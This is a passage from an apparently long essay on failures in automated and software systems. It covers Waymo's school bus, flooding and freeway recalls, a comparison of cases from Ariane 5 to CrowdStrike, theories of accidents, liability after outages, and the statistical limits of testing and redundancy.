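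The older software also tried not to block buses, but that did not have this result. As with the circuit breakers and data centres in Virginia, the harm came from combining two functions that each made sense on their own.

Waymo's engineers found the cause in October and wrote a fix that stops the car from prioritising getting out of the way over staying stopped. They installed it in stages from 5 to 17 November. Tanya Topka, the head of defect investigations at NHTSA, then asked whether the company had a fix and planned to file a recall. Waymo filed one on 10 December, covering 3,067 cars, and reported that the behaviour had caused no collisions.

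There were already signs that this defect was not the whole problem. Waymo linked 12 citations to it, all between 25 September and 14 November, but Austin alone had documented 19 violations. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Atlanta's schools counted nine violations from May 2025 onwards, a period that starts months before the new predictions.

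### Violations after the fix

Waymo had received 20 citations in Austin by 1 December. The district asked it to stop driving during the hours when students were using the buses, and the company refused, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*. In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses and a parking lot for a four-hour test with two of its cars. Two or three more violations followed, an official told School Transportation News (*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*). By mid-January the district's count had reached 24.

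At least one of the later violations had a different cause. On 12 January 2026 a Waymo car stopped for an Austin school bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out, but the assistant answered "No". The car then drove past, as did five other vehicles. This account is from a preliminary report by the US transport accident investigator, the NTSB, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Waymo's November correction could not have prevented this mistake, because a person gave the wrong answer.

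On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo cars. The agency wrote that most of the school bus incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, the date Waymo gave for finishing the fix. The query will examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out that the query is not a finding that the fix failed. Waymo replied that it had significantly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

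NHTSA's "majority" is hard to interpret because the agency keeps the total confidential and the two periods differ in length. If it had counted 40 incidents in the three months before the fix and 60 in the year after, most would have come after the fix even though the rate had dropped from about 13 a month to 5. Closer attention from schools and investigators may also have uncovered more of the later incidents.

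Waymo's reply is somewhat convincing, at least for Austin, where every bus has cameras. At one violation every two weeks, the cameras would have recorded about ten in the roughly 20 school weeks between late March and early November. If there really were no citations, the cars' behaviour there has probably improved. But later updates may be the reason, and the recall query concerns the November fix. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Philip Koopman, who testified against Toyota, also concluded that the recall had not fully solved the problem.

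### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road in San Antonio. The software detected water that might be too deep to cross, but the car slowed down without stopping. The flood swept it away, according to The Washington Times (2026). Waymo recalled 3,791 cars in May.

The sensors worked, and the error was in how the software used their information. Waymo did not explain the choice in its filing. In general, a camera can show the surface of water but not its depth, and a car that stops for every puddle on a fast road may be hit from behind. The software therefore has to weigh the risk of driving into deep water against the risk of a rear-end collision, with poor information about both.

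Waymo's interim remedy did not change this judgement. On the day of the accident, the company used weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads likely to flood, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). This works only where Waymo can predict flooding. In May it paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

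### Closed freeway lanes

Six Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix in April 2026, five of them on the same day. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had given its cars better information about closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes where construction was under way.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributed the May events to software that had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Waymo stopped freeway driving again, recalled 3,871 cars in June and updated them all by 29 June. The update improved recognition of construction zones, gave them a higher priority and made a car slow down if it might already be in one.

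The problem came back between 1 October and 9 November, when eleven cars entered closed freeway lanes, according to the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*. Three of them did so on 9 November, three days after Waymo tightened limits on where its cars could drive. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the driverless cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard". Waymo then stopped freeway service in other states too. It filed a new recall on 19 November and was still working on the remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The company reported no collisions or injuries from these events.

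A second recall that day followed a collision in May. A Waymo car had correctly stopped for a police officer's hand signal. Crossing traffic then hid the officer from view, and when the way ahead looked clear, the car pulled out and hit another vehicle. The software did not retain the officer's instruction once the officer was out of view. Waymo completed an update for this on 6 November.

### The San Francisco power cut

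On 20 December 2025 a power cut turned off traffic signals across a large part of San Francisco, and many Waymo cars stopped in the street. Waymo said in a blog post a few days later that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and that they had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes requests confirmation from a remote assistant before proceeding, a check Waymo had introduced as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. During the power cut, so many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

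An invented example shows how quickly the delay can grow. Suppose that the assistants can answer 40 requests a minute and that 60 arrive:

```
backlog after 30 minutes:   30 × (60 - 40) = 600 requests
wait for the next car:      600 / 40       = 15 minutes
```

Amazon's servers had been stuck in a similar queue two months earlier. A small staff can support a large fleet as long as the cars need help at different times, but a power cut makes them all need it at once. Waymo said it would give its cars information about outages so that they could cross junctions with unlit traffic lights more decisively. This would shift some decisions at those junctions from the assistants to the software.

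### How Waymo compares with human drivers

Waymo's overall safety record is good. In December 2025 it said that its cars had 91 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the same cities, 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, and 80 percent fewer crashes with any injury. The fleet had passed 100 million miles in July 2025 and was adding about two million a week.

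To make such comparisons, Waymo counts its own crashes using the reports that NHTSA requires and estimates the human crash rate from police records and traffic data for the areas where its cars drive. The estimate needs adjusting because people do not report many of their minor crashes. According to the California State Assembly, driverless car companies reported 927 crashes to NHTSA in 12 months, but that number means little without the miles driven and the severity of each crash.

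Outside evidence broadly supports the company's claim. NPR cites analyses by Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI that found Waymo's cars safer than human drivers. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) includes an analysis of federal data, which found that Waymo's accidents in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the fleet grew, while its crash rate per mile fell.

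The comparison has limits, though. The human average includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so a car can beat it and still do worse than a careful person. The 2025 figures are also weak evidence about freeway safety, since Waymo didn't begin running robotaxis on California's freeways until November of that year, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. Crash rates also leave out near misses. None of the 24 violations in Austin caused a collision, so they didn't affect Waymo's crash statistics.

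On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica hit a child who ran into the road near an elementary school from behind a double-parked SUV, causing minor injuries. Waymo said the car braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before it hit her, and that according to its peer-reviewed model, an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14. That comparison may depend heavily on the model's assumptions.

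This comparison covers the braking but not whether a careful driver would already have been driving more slowly with children and a crossing guard nearby. NHTSA is investigating how Waymo's cars are meant to behave near schools at those hours, including how closely they keep to speed limits.

### One blind spot in every car

A fleet can be much safer than human drivers overall and much more dangerous in one situation. Suppose that a million miles of driving include 100 encounters with stopped school buses, and that people and robotaxis cause injury crashes at these invented rates:

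| Injury crashes per million miles | Human drivers | Robotaxis |
|---|---|---|
| Near stopped school buses | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| Everywhere else | 3.999 | 0.7 |
| Total | 4 | 0.8 |

The robotaxis have 80 percent fewer injury crashes, the same reduction that Waymo reports, but they are 100 times as dangerous near school buses. Encounters with school buses are so rare that this danger barely affects the average. Schoolchildren bear the added risk, although everyone on the road benefits from the overall reduction in crashes.

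Human drivers' blind spots differ from person to person, but cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake in the same conditions. This is why seven of them could drive into closed lanes in one day. Shared software also means that one correction can improve every car overnight, whereas human drivers have to learn individually.

Waymo's 24 citations were a tiny share of the more than 7,000 the district had issued to vehicles that passed its buses. But about 98 percent of the people cited in the first semester did not receive a second citation, Assistant Chief Travis Pickford of Austin's police said in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. His comparison of Waymo with human drivers is somewhat unfair, because one person meets far fewer school buses than a whole fleet does, and would be less likely to receive a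 second citation even without learning anything. Violations per encounter would be a better measure, but neither Waymo nor the district has published that figure.

### Why a fix is hard to confirm

After the Ariane 5 accident, engineers knew which conversion had failed and could test it with values on either side of its limit.

"Stopped school bus" has no such limit. The law refers to flashing lights and a stop arm, but the software receives pixels and laser reflections. A van may hide half the bus, low sun may wash out the lights, or a camera may capture an image between flashes. Bus makers use different lights, and whether oncoming traffic has to stop can depend on the state and how the road is divided. Engineers could write down all of these cases and the list would still be incomplete.

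They therefore define the bus partly through examples, and a test covers only the examples they thought to include. Waymo said it worked with the Austin district to collect data on "various light patterns and conditions", which adds examples but cannot cover every case.

There may also be no single faulty line of code to correct. The school bus defect arose from new predictions interacting with an older feature, and the failure at closed freeway lanes involved recognition, priorities or both. Retraining a network can change many of its parameters at once, so an update that helps near school buses may alter how the car drives elsewhere. Engineers can look for such side effects by replaying recorded encounters, but they can test only situations they have recorded or imagined.

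Rare failures are also hard to find in staged tests. Waymo says its cars encounter school buses thousands of times a week, while schools in Austin and Atlanta recorded a few dozen violations over several months, so the failure rate may be below 1 in 1,000 encounters. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, 200 staged approaches to a bus would have about an 82 percent chance of showing no failure. Ordinary service provides far more encounters, but any failures there could endanger children at bus stops.

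A restriction is easier to confirm than a change in how the software interprets the road. Waymo can check within minutes that none of its driverless cars is on a freeway, but it may need months to learn whether they now recognise closed lanes. But the restriction has to be simple. The limits Waymo set on 6 November were meant to keep its cars away from closed lanes, but they depended on knowing where those lanes were, and three cars still drove into one.

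## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table below compares the eight cases. CrowdStrike and Microsoft have separate rows because their updates failed in different ways. The Waymo row covers only incidents involving stopped school buses.

| Case | Where the defect entered | Why tests missed it | What the backup did | Did operators know? | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane 5, 1996 | Requirements that left out the new trajectory | No test ran the real unit on that trajectory | Failed first, in the same way | Nobody had time to act | None |
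| Starliner, 2019 | Code that left out a condition; incomplete interface documents | Tests stopped at separation or used an emulator | Ground controllers lacked a steady radio link | Yes | Landed after two days without docking |
| North American blackout, 2003 | Code (race condition) | The collision needed a window of milliseconds | Took over the stalled program, then failed | Not for about 90 minutes | Up to four days |
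| Virginia data centres, 2024–2026 | Interaction between settings on the grid and at the sites | Each owner could test only its own equipment | Worked, which removed demand from the grid | They saw demand fall but did not know the sites' settings | Grid stable within minutes |
| Amazon, 2025 | Code that had drifted from a sound design | Rare timing, and no model of this system | Spare enactors could not repair the damage | Yes, but finding the cause took 50 minutes | 14.5 hours |
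| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Code and its definition disagreed; a data file exposed this | Test patterns accepted any value in the new field | Restarting often repeated the crash | Yes | Ten days to reach 99 percent |
| Microsoft, 2026 | Code (competition for a lock) | Load tests used servers with fewer cores | Remaining servers took on the load and stalled | Yes, but finding the cause took eight hours | Almost 24 hours |
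| Toyota, 2005 Camry | Disputed | Disputed | Depended partly on the task it guarded, according to Barr | Drivers could not see the software's state | Restarting erases the evidence |
| Waymo, 2025–2026 | Interaction between new predictions and an older rule | Nobody can list every possible scene | A remote assistant gave a wrong answer in one case | Bus cameras recorded many violations | Fix within two months, but violations continued |

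Five of the eight failures other than Toyota's came from two things that did not fit together, such as a guidance unit and a rocket it was not designed for. In the remaining three (the 2003 blackout, Amazon and Microsoft), simultaneous processes interfered with one another. None of the eight was a simple error that gives a wrong answer every time, probably because ordinary tests find those before release.

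The failures differ more in how easily someone could have prevented them. A slightly longer simulation would have exposed Starliner's clock error, and one more test pattern would have exposed CrowdStrike's mismatch. Ordinary tests were unlikely to find the race conditions at FirstEnergy and Amazon, and finding them required careful design reviews or a model of the system. In Virginia in 2024, nobody had all the information needed for a useful test.

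Backups failed mostly because they shared something with the equipment they were meant to replace. The backup on Ariane 5 had the same defect, FirstEnergy's received the same corrupted data, and Microsoft's received the same traffic. In Virginia, by contrast, the backup power worked as intended, but it was designed to protect the sites and not the grid.

Knowing about a failure helped only when people also had time and a way to respond. FirstEnergy's operators had about an hour to act between the first line failure and the cascade, but did not know they needed to. Ariane 5 broke up less than three seconds after its first guidance unit shut down, so even a perfect alarm would have made no difference.

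### A larger sample from NASA

Eight cases are too few to show how common these features are. Lorraine Prokop, NASA's technical fellow for software, classified 55 incidents from 1962 to 2023 in *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*. Over two years, two NASA teams searched mission archives, aviation reports, books and journals for incidents in which software behaved unexpectedly and could, in hindsight, have been written differently. Each incident also had to result in a death, a lost mission, lost time or revenue, or a significant close call.

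Thirty-one of the incidents involved spacecraft, and only six came from outside aerospace. The list includes Ariane 5, Starliner and the 2003 blackout. The categories below overlap:

| Finding | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The software gave wrong output | 47 | 85% |
| The software went silent (stopped or lagged badly) | 8 | 15% |
| Additional code could have prevented the incident | 22 | 40% |
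| The cause was a traditional programming or computer science error | 10 | 18% |
| Nobody could reasonably have foreseen the problem | 9 | 16% |
| A restart would have cured the problem | 4 | 7% |

The difference between wrong output and silence matters because a simple timer can detect a program that has stopped, while detecting a wrong answer requires an independent way to judge what the right one would look like. The 85 percent figure may not apply outside aerospace, since all three incidents that Prokop classes as commercial went silent: the 2003 blackout, an Amazon outage in 2020 and a Facebook outage in 2021.

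Missing code is hard for testers to catch because they usually check existing code against written requirements. The 40 percent figure may be too low. Prokop judged that adding code could not have prevented the Ariane 5, Starliner and blackout incidents. But Ariane 5 needed a range check, Starliner needed an instruction to wait for the right phase of the countdown, and the blackout software needed a lock, all of which are additional code. Counting those three incidents would raise the share to 45 percent. Prokop acknowledges that several of these judgements are subjective.

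The 7 percent figure for restarts probably understates how often they work, because a computer that freezes, restarts and carries on rarely causes a serious incident. If 1,000 computers froze, a restart cured 990 of them and the other ten caused accidents, a study of the accidents would find that restarting never works. The figure is still a good reason not to rely on restarts alone. The classification is also uncertain, since the paper counts the 2003 alarm failure as curable by a restart and slides by Prokop (2024) do not. Restarting one server did not bring the alarms back, but a cold reboot of the whole system did.

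### Normal accidents or missing controls

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed one explanation for such failures after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he sorted systems by two properties. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. In a tightly coupled system, one event leads quickly to the next, with little slack and few chances to intervene. Perrow argued that if a system has both properties, small failures will eventually combine in a way nobody expected and spread before anyone understands them. He called these accidents normal because they follow from the system's structure, not because they are frequent. Extra safety devices can add to the danger because they give the system more parts that can interact.

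The Amazon outage fits this description well, because reliability features combined to cause it. The Virginia disconnections also fit. CrowdStrike's defect does not fit, because a missing input is a simple mistake. Tight coupling explains only why the mistake reached millions of computers before anyone could stop it.

The theory is also hard to test, because no accident can count against it if an accident is itself a reason to reclassify a system. Perrow classed power grids as tightly coupled but fairly simple, so the 2003 blackout looks like a counterexample, though one could answer that computers have since made grids complex.

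Nancy Leveson treats accidents as failures of control. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she argues that every hazard needs a constraint, such as "never delete the plan in use", and a person, program or institution to enforce it. Whoever or whatever enforces the constraint also needs accurate feedback about the system. Her method asks engineers to consider four ways in which a control action can be unsafe, and the cases include an example of each:

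- A necessary action does not happen. Starliner skipped the burn that should have put it into orbit.
- A harmful action happens. Ariane 5's main computer swung the nozzles while the rocket was flying straight.
- An action happens at the wrong time. Amazon's slow enactor applied a plan long after newer ones had replaced it.
- An action lasts too long. Ariane 5's alignment program kept running after lift-off.

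Engineers can ask these questions before anything goes wrong, though they still have to imagine how extreme conditions might become. Amazon's team had considered late plans, but none as late as the one that caused the outage.

Leveson's account can be made to fit all eight undisputed failures, but this is weaker support than it seems, because after any accident someone can name a constraint that would have prevented it. Hazards that people had already recognised but not controlled are better evidence. NERC had described the Virginia problem well before the largest disconnection, and FirstEnergy's staff knew their alarms could fail, but nobody had put an effective control in place for either. Both omissions can be explained without Perrow's theory.

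Perrow and Leveson can both be right, because his claim is about a whole system over many years and hers is about each accident. If a system contained 1,000 dangerous interactions and engineers had a 99.9 percent chance of controlling each one, every accident would be preventable, but the chance of missing at least one interaction would be 63 percent (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). The two writers still disagree about what to do. Perrow wanted society to abandon nuclear power, while Leveson thinks engineers can redesign dangerous systems, in part by making them simpler and less tightly coupled. The cases support her position more, since most of these failures had at least one specific and affordable remedy.

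### Organisations that rarely fail

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, answered Perrow by studying organisations that do dangerous, complicated work with very few accidents. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes flight operations on US aircraft carriers. The crews are young and change constantly, yet jets take off and land in quick succession on a crowded deck. Crews train continually, and several people watch the same operation. When the pace rises, authority moves from the senior officers to whoever has the relevant skill. Even the most junior sailor on deck must stop flights if they see a danger.

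At FirstEnergy, by contrast, the computer staff did not tell the operators about the server failures. Habits like those on the carriers might have limited the blackout without any change to the software.

But such habits depend on practice. A carrier's crew learns from thousands of landings, including many that nearly go wrong. Ariane 5's engineers had no earlier flights of that rocket to learn from, and a race condition may go unnoticed until it causes harm. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan examined how the US military handled nuclear weapons, an activity with a reputation for high reliability, and found a series of near-accidents that he thought fitted Perrow's theory better than the optimistic view.

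Leveson and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, object that reliability and safety are different. Both of Ariane 5's guidance units reliably did what their specification required, yet the rocket was lost. Organisational habits can help people notice and report trouble, but they don't ensure that the requirements are right.

### Why strong motives were not enough

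All these organisations wanted to avoid failure, but they also had deadlines and budgets. A project manager sees the cost of an extra test immediately and may never see its benefit. Such pressure can lead to failures like the loss of Lunar Trailblazer.

Bad decisions about testing are hard to correct when failures are rare. Suppose a yearly test costs $1 million and reduces the annual chance of a $500 million disaster from 2 percent to 1 percent. The test prevents about $5 million in losses a year on average. But over ten years, a company that skips it still has an 82 percent chance of avoiding disaster, compared with 90 percent for a company that runs it. Most managers who skip the test will therefore save $10 million and never learn that they doubled the risk.

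If the company bears less than $100 million of that $500 million and other people bear the rest, the test costs the company more than it saves it, although it still saves society money overall. FirstEnergy's customers and neighbours, for example, bore most of the cost of the 2003 blackout.

This cannot explain all the cases. The European space programme lost its own rocket, and Boeing bore heavy costs after Starliner's first flight. Greater liability would have given them little more reason to prevent the failures, because their engineers did not believe the dangerous conditions would arise.

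### Who paid for the CrowdStrike outage

The lawsuits over CrowdStrike's faulty update in July 2024 give some idea of how much of a loss the company that caused it has to bear. Delta Air Lines says it cancelled more than 7,000 flights and lost about $500 million (Reuters, *CrowdStrike Defeats Lawsuit Over Major Outage*, 2026). A lawyer for CrowdStrike argued that the company's liability should be less than $10 million, or under 2% of Delta's claimed loss (Associated Press, *Delta and CrowdStrike clash over $500 million outage blame*, 2024).

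Software contracts commonly cap what a supplier must pay in damages, sometimes at the fees the customer has paid. Courts are often unwilling to apply these caps to gross negligence, which is much worse than ordinary carelessness, so Delta has a strong reason to allege gross negligence. Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) reports that a Georgia judge ruled in May 2025 that the airline could try to prove it. The two sides were still gathering evidence when CrowdStrike published its report for the quarter ending in April 2026.

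Passengers have had less success. A federal judge in Texas dismissed their claims in June 2025 because the US Airline Deregulation Act overrode them (Computer Weekly, *Texas judge throws out second lawsuit over CrowdStrike outage*). The Fifth Circuit appeals court upheld the decision in May 2026 without giving reasons (*Del Rio v. CrowdStrike*). A passenger asked the Supreme Court to take the case that September (Curley, 2026, *Flyer Says Justices Must Hear CrowdStrike Tech-Outage Suit*).

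Bloomberg Tax's *CrowdStrike Defeats Air Traveler Class Action Over Mass Outage* reports one argument against the passengers, that suppliers facing such claims would charge airlines more. They probably would, but liability is supposed to work that way. A higher price would make airlines pay for the risk, and a supplier with safer software could charge less.

Shareholders also sued, alleging that CrowdStrike had no quality assurance team and put "speed over everything else". The same judge dismissed their case in January 2026 because they had not plausibly shown an intent to defraud. The ruling did not settle whether the company's testing had been adequate.

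By the end of April 2026 CrowdStrike had recorded about $196 million in expenses related to the outage, after insurance, according to its *Commitments and Contingencies* and later quarterly report. That figure excludes the special terms CrowdStrike offered its customers, and is about two fifths of what Delta alone says it lost. Investors reacted far more strongly, and CrowdStrike's shares fell by 32 percent in 11 days, reducing the company's value by $25 billion. A fall like that is a powerful warning to executives, but it doesn't compensate the people who were stranded. The business has also recovered enough that CrowdStrike raised its financial forecast for the year when it announced its results for the quarter ending in July 2026.

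Making suppliers pay for all losses would create a different problem, since customers influence how much they lose. CrowdStrike and Microsoft say that Delta turned down their offers of help. An airline that expected full compensation would have less reason to maintain systems that can recover quickly. Some customers may also recover their losses elsewhere. One insurer told a court that third parties had already fully compensated United Airlines, according to Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*.

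### The successes nobody investigates

A system that works for 20 years usually doesn't get the kind of inquiry that follows a large failure. An early study by Robyn Lutz is a partial exception because it covers errors that could each have led to a failure like Ariane 5's. *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (Colyer, 2017) reports that Lutz examined 87 safety-related software errors from the Voyager spacecraft and 122 from Galileo, which developers had caught before the software went into use.

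The Space Shuttle's software also has a good record. It appears three times in Prokop's list, for a postponed launch, an underperforming engine and an interrupted fuelling, but physical failures, not software, destroyed both Shuttles that NASA lost. Another 1.4 million lines of code were used to build and test the flight software, according to the National Research Council's *Statistical Software Engineering* (1996). NASA held this supporting code to the same standard, because a defect in it could hide one in the flight software.

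It is hard to judge how dangerous a practice is from failures alone. Starliner's engineers tested with an emulator, but so do the engineers of many spacecraft that fly without trouble. Finding that nine in ten failed projects used emulators would mean little if nine in ten successful ones did too. The case against Starliner's emulator is still strong, because investigators traced the missed defect to a particular gap in it.

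### A blackout without a software defect

Some of the largest failures of automated systems have little to do with defective code. On 28 April 2025, Spain and Portugal lost power in Europe's most severe blackout in 20 years. It affected more than 50 million people, some for as long as 16 hours. A 49-member expert panel blamed many interacting factors, including gaps in voltage control, in a final report published by the association of Europe's grid operators (ENTSO-E, 2026).

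The mechanism resembles the second wave of disconnections in Virginia, but with power plants instead of data centres. Voltage on a grid depends partly on reactive power, which does no useful work but is needed to sustain electric and magnetic fields. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage. According to POWER's analysis of the report, Spain's rules made wind and solar plants absorb it in proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage. When the plants produced less, they also absorbed less, and the voltage rose. This made other generators disconnect to avoid damage, which reduced absorption again and raised the voltage further. The main links to France disconnected 24 seconds after the first large loss of generation.

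Several conditions left little room for error. Spain allowed higher voltages than most of Europe, close to the level at which generators could disconnect. Some generators were set to disconnect even earlier than the rules allowed. Operators had equipment that could have lowered the voltage, but they had to switch it on by hand. They had also just calmed two episodes of grid oscillation with measures that raised the voltage.

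The speed of the collapse and the number of interacting causes fit Perrow's theory. But the panel's simulations indicated that larger reserves of reactive power control could have prevented it, and generators were breaking existing limits, which supports Leveson. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* also quotes the panel report's finding that much more inertia (the resistance of heavy spinning generators to changes in speed) would not have kept the two countries synchronised with the rest of Europe. This contradicts the popular explanation that the grid had too little inertia.

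None of the main factors in the blackout was a coding error, although the generators' settings were a kind of configuration, like those of the Virginia data centres. Whether the blackout counts as a software failure therefore depends on the definition, as do any statistics about such failures. The automatic defences worked as designed, disconnecting customers to correct a shortage of power, but the problem was excessive voltage, which losing demand tends to make worse. The panel recommended new defences against rapid rises in voltage.

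## Why testing and proof cannot rule out failure

In most of these cases, the conditions that caused the failure had never come up in a test. The engineers could have tested more conditions, but not all of them, even if the program had been much smaller.

A program's state is the set of values it holds at one moment. Tripakis (2019), in *Formal System Modeling*, considers a program with only three variables, each a 32-bit whole number. Each variable has about 4.3 billion possible values, so the program has this many states:

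```
2^32 × 2^32 × 2^32 = 2^96 = about 8 × 10^28
```

Three 32-bit variables have about 8 × 10^28 possible combinations of values. A computer that tested a billion combinations every second would need about 2.5 trillion years to test them all, and a fourth variable would multiply that time by about 4.3 billion. Researchers call this growth state explosion.

Testers can't try every input, so they try a few from each group that the program should treat alike. But they can get the groups wrong. Most testers would have put a flight plan with two waypoints called DVL in the same group as any other flight plan.

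Race conditions add another difficulty, because testers would also have to try every order of the steps. If n processes each take k steps, the number of possible orders is (nk)! ÷ (k!)ⁿ, according to Bindal, Bansal and Lal (2012), in *Variable and Thread Bounding for Systematic Testing of Multithreaded Programs*. For two processes, it grows like this:

| Steps in each process | Possible orders |
|---|---|
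| 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 20 |
| 10 | 184,756 |
| 20 | 138 billion |
| 100 | about 10⁵⁹ |

Chris Hobbs, a developer at the operating system company QNX, gives an example in Electronic Design's *The Limits of Testing in Safe Systems*. Two processes each add 1 to a shared number x ten times, starting from zero. Hobbs ran the program 10,000 times, and x always ended between 10 and 20. Teachers used the program as a class exercise for years, believing that no other result was possible, until a student found that x can end as low as 2:

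```
A reads 0
B completes nine additions:            x = 9
A writes 0 + 1:                        x = 1
B reads 1
A completes its other nine additions:  x = 10
B writes 1 + 1:                        x = 2
```

A model checker, the kind of tool Amazon uses with TLA+, finds a path to this result immediately, because many different orders pass through the same states and this program has only about 77,000 states. As programs grow, they soon have too many states for a checker to explore.

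Most timing defects are easier to find than this one. Bindal and colleagues cite experiments in which every known defect in several real programs could be triggered with at most two forced switches between processes, so a tool can start with the execution orders that have two or fewer. But four processes of 10,000 steps each still have over a billion such orders.

### How much testing would be enough

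Instead of trying every condition, engineers can run a program under realistic conditions and use statistics to put a limit on its failure rate. If a program fails at a constant rate of r per hour, its chance of running for T hours without a failure is e^(−rT). To be confident at level C that the true rate is below r, the engineers need a failure-free test long enough to bring this chance down to 1 − C:

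```
e^(-rT) = 1 - C
T = -ln(1 - C) / r
```

At 95 percent confidence, −ln(0.05) is about 3. Applied to the FAA's limits for aircraft, the formula gives these test times:

| Failure condition | Permitted rate per hour | Failure-free test | On one machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 hours | 34 years |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million hours | 3,400 years |
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion hours | 340,000 years |

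If the program fails once during the test, the 3 in the calculation rises to about 4.7. If the engineers then fix the program, they have to start the test again, because the fix may have introduced another defect.

Testing many copies of a system at once shortens the wait for a failure, but not enough. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Engineers testing one copy would wait 1.14 million years on average to see it fail. With 10,000 copies, they would still wait 114 years for the first failure, and Butler and Finelli noted that few projects could afford to test more than ten.

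Cheap computing has since made far longer tests possible, as Littlewood and Strigini accepted in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), which revisits their earlier work. A company with 100,000 processors, each simulating flight ten times faster than real time, could simulate 3 billion hours in about four months. They argued that the main doubt then becomes whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that judges the answers is right. Starliner's emulator, for example, had the wrong thruster map, and running it for 3 billion hours would not have corrected it.

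Fixing defects as they appear cannot rule out failure either. The defects that cause the most failures tend to show up first, so later ones take longer to find, and fixing them improves reliability less. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites data from large systems in which about a third of the defects each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

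They also calculated that after 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, an observer with no prior opinion should see a 50 percent chance of another 1,000 without one. Anyone who is confident of a billion hours after such a test must therefore be relying on other evidence, such as the developers' record. That evidence is usually weak too. If a method has succeeded on all ten projects that used it, the same kind of calculation gives it an 11 in 12 chance of succeeding on the next.

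### Testing cars by driving them

The formula requires less testing for cars, because human drivers set a lower standard. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* that driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that their death rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

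That distance applies only if the cars cause no deaths. If their true death rate were the same as that of human drivers, measuring it to within 20 percent would take about 8.8 billion miles. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so a few million miles can be enough to compare injury rates.

When Kalra and Paddock published these figures in 2016, Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles. At the pace Waymo reported in 2025, its fleet would reach 275 million miles in early 2027. But the formula holds only if the system stays the same throughout the test. Waymo keeps changing its software, so miles driven under an old version are only indirect evidence about the current one.

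### Whether separately written programs fail separately

Redundancy seems to offer a way to avoid these enormous tests. If three programs each fail on one input in 1,000, and their failures are independent, two or more will fail together on only about three inputs in a million. A system that uses the majority output would then be far more reliable than any of the three. Copies of one program fail on the same inputs, as Ariane 5 showed, so engineers have separate teams write programs from the same specification, a method called N-version programming.

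In the 1980s, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* describes how 27 students at two universities each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, and the researchers then ran all 27 on a million simulated cases.

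Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst gave the right answer more than 99 percent of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if the programs failed independently. On two of those cases, eight programs failed at once.

Some students independently made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one student checked for only one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line.

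Voting still helped. The table uses the researchers' published averages, and the middle row follows from the programs' individual failure rates:

| System | Failures per million cases |
|---|---|
| One program | 700 |
| Majority of three, if failures were independent | about 1 |
| Majority of three, as measured | 40 |

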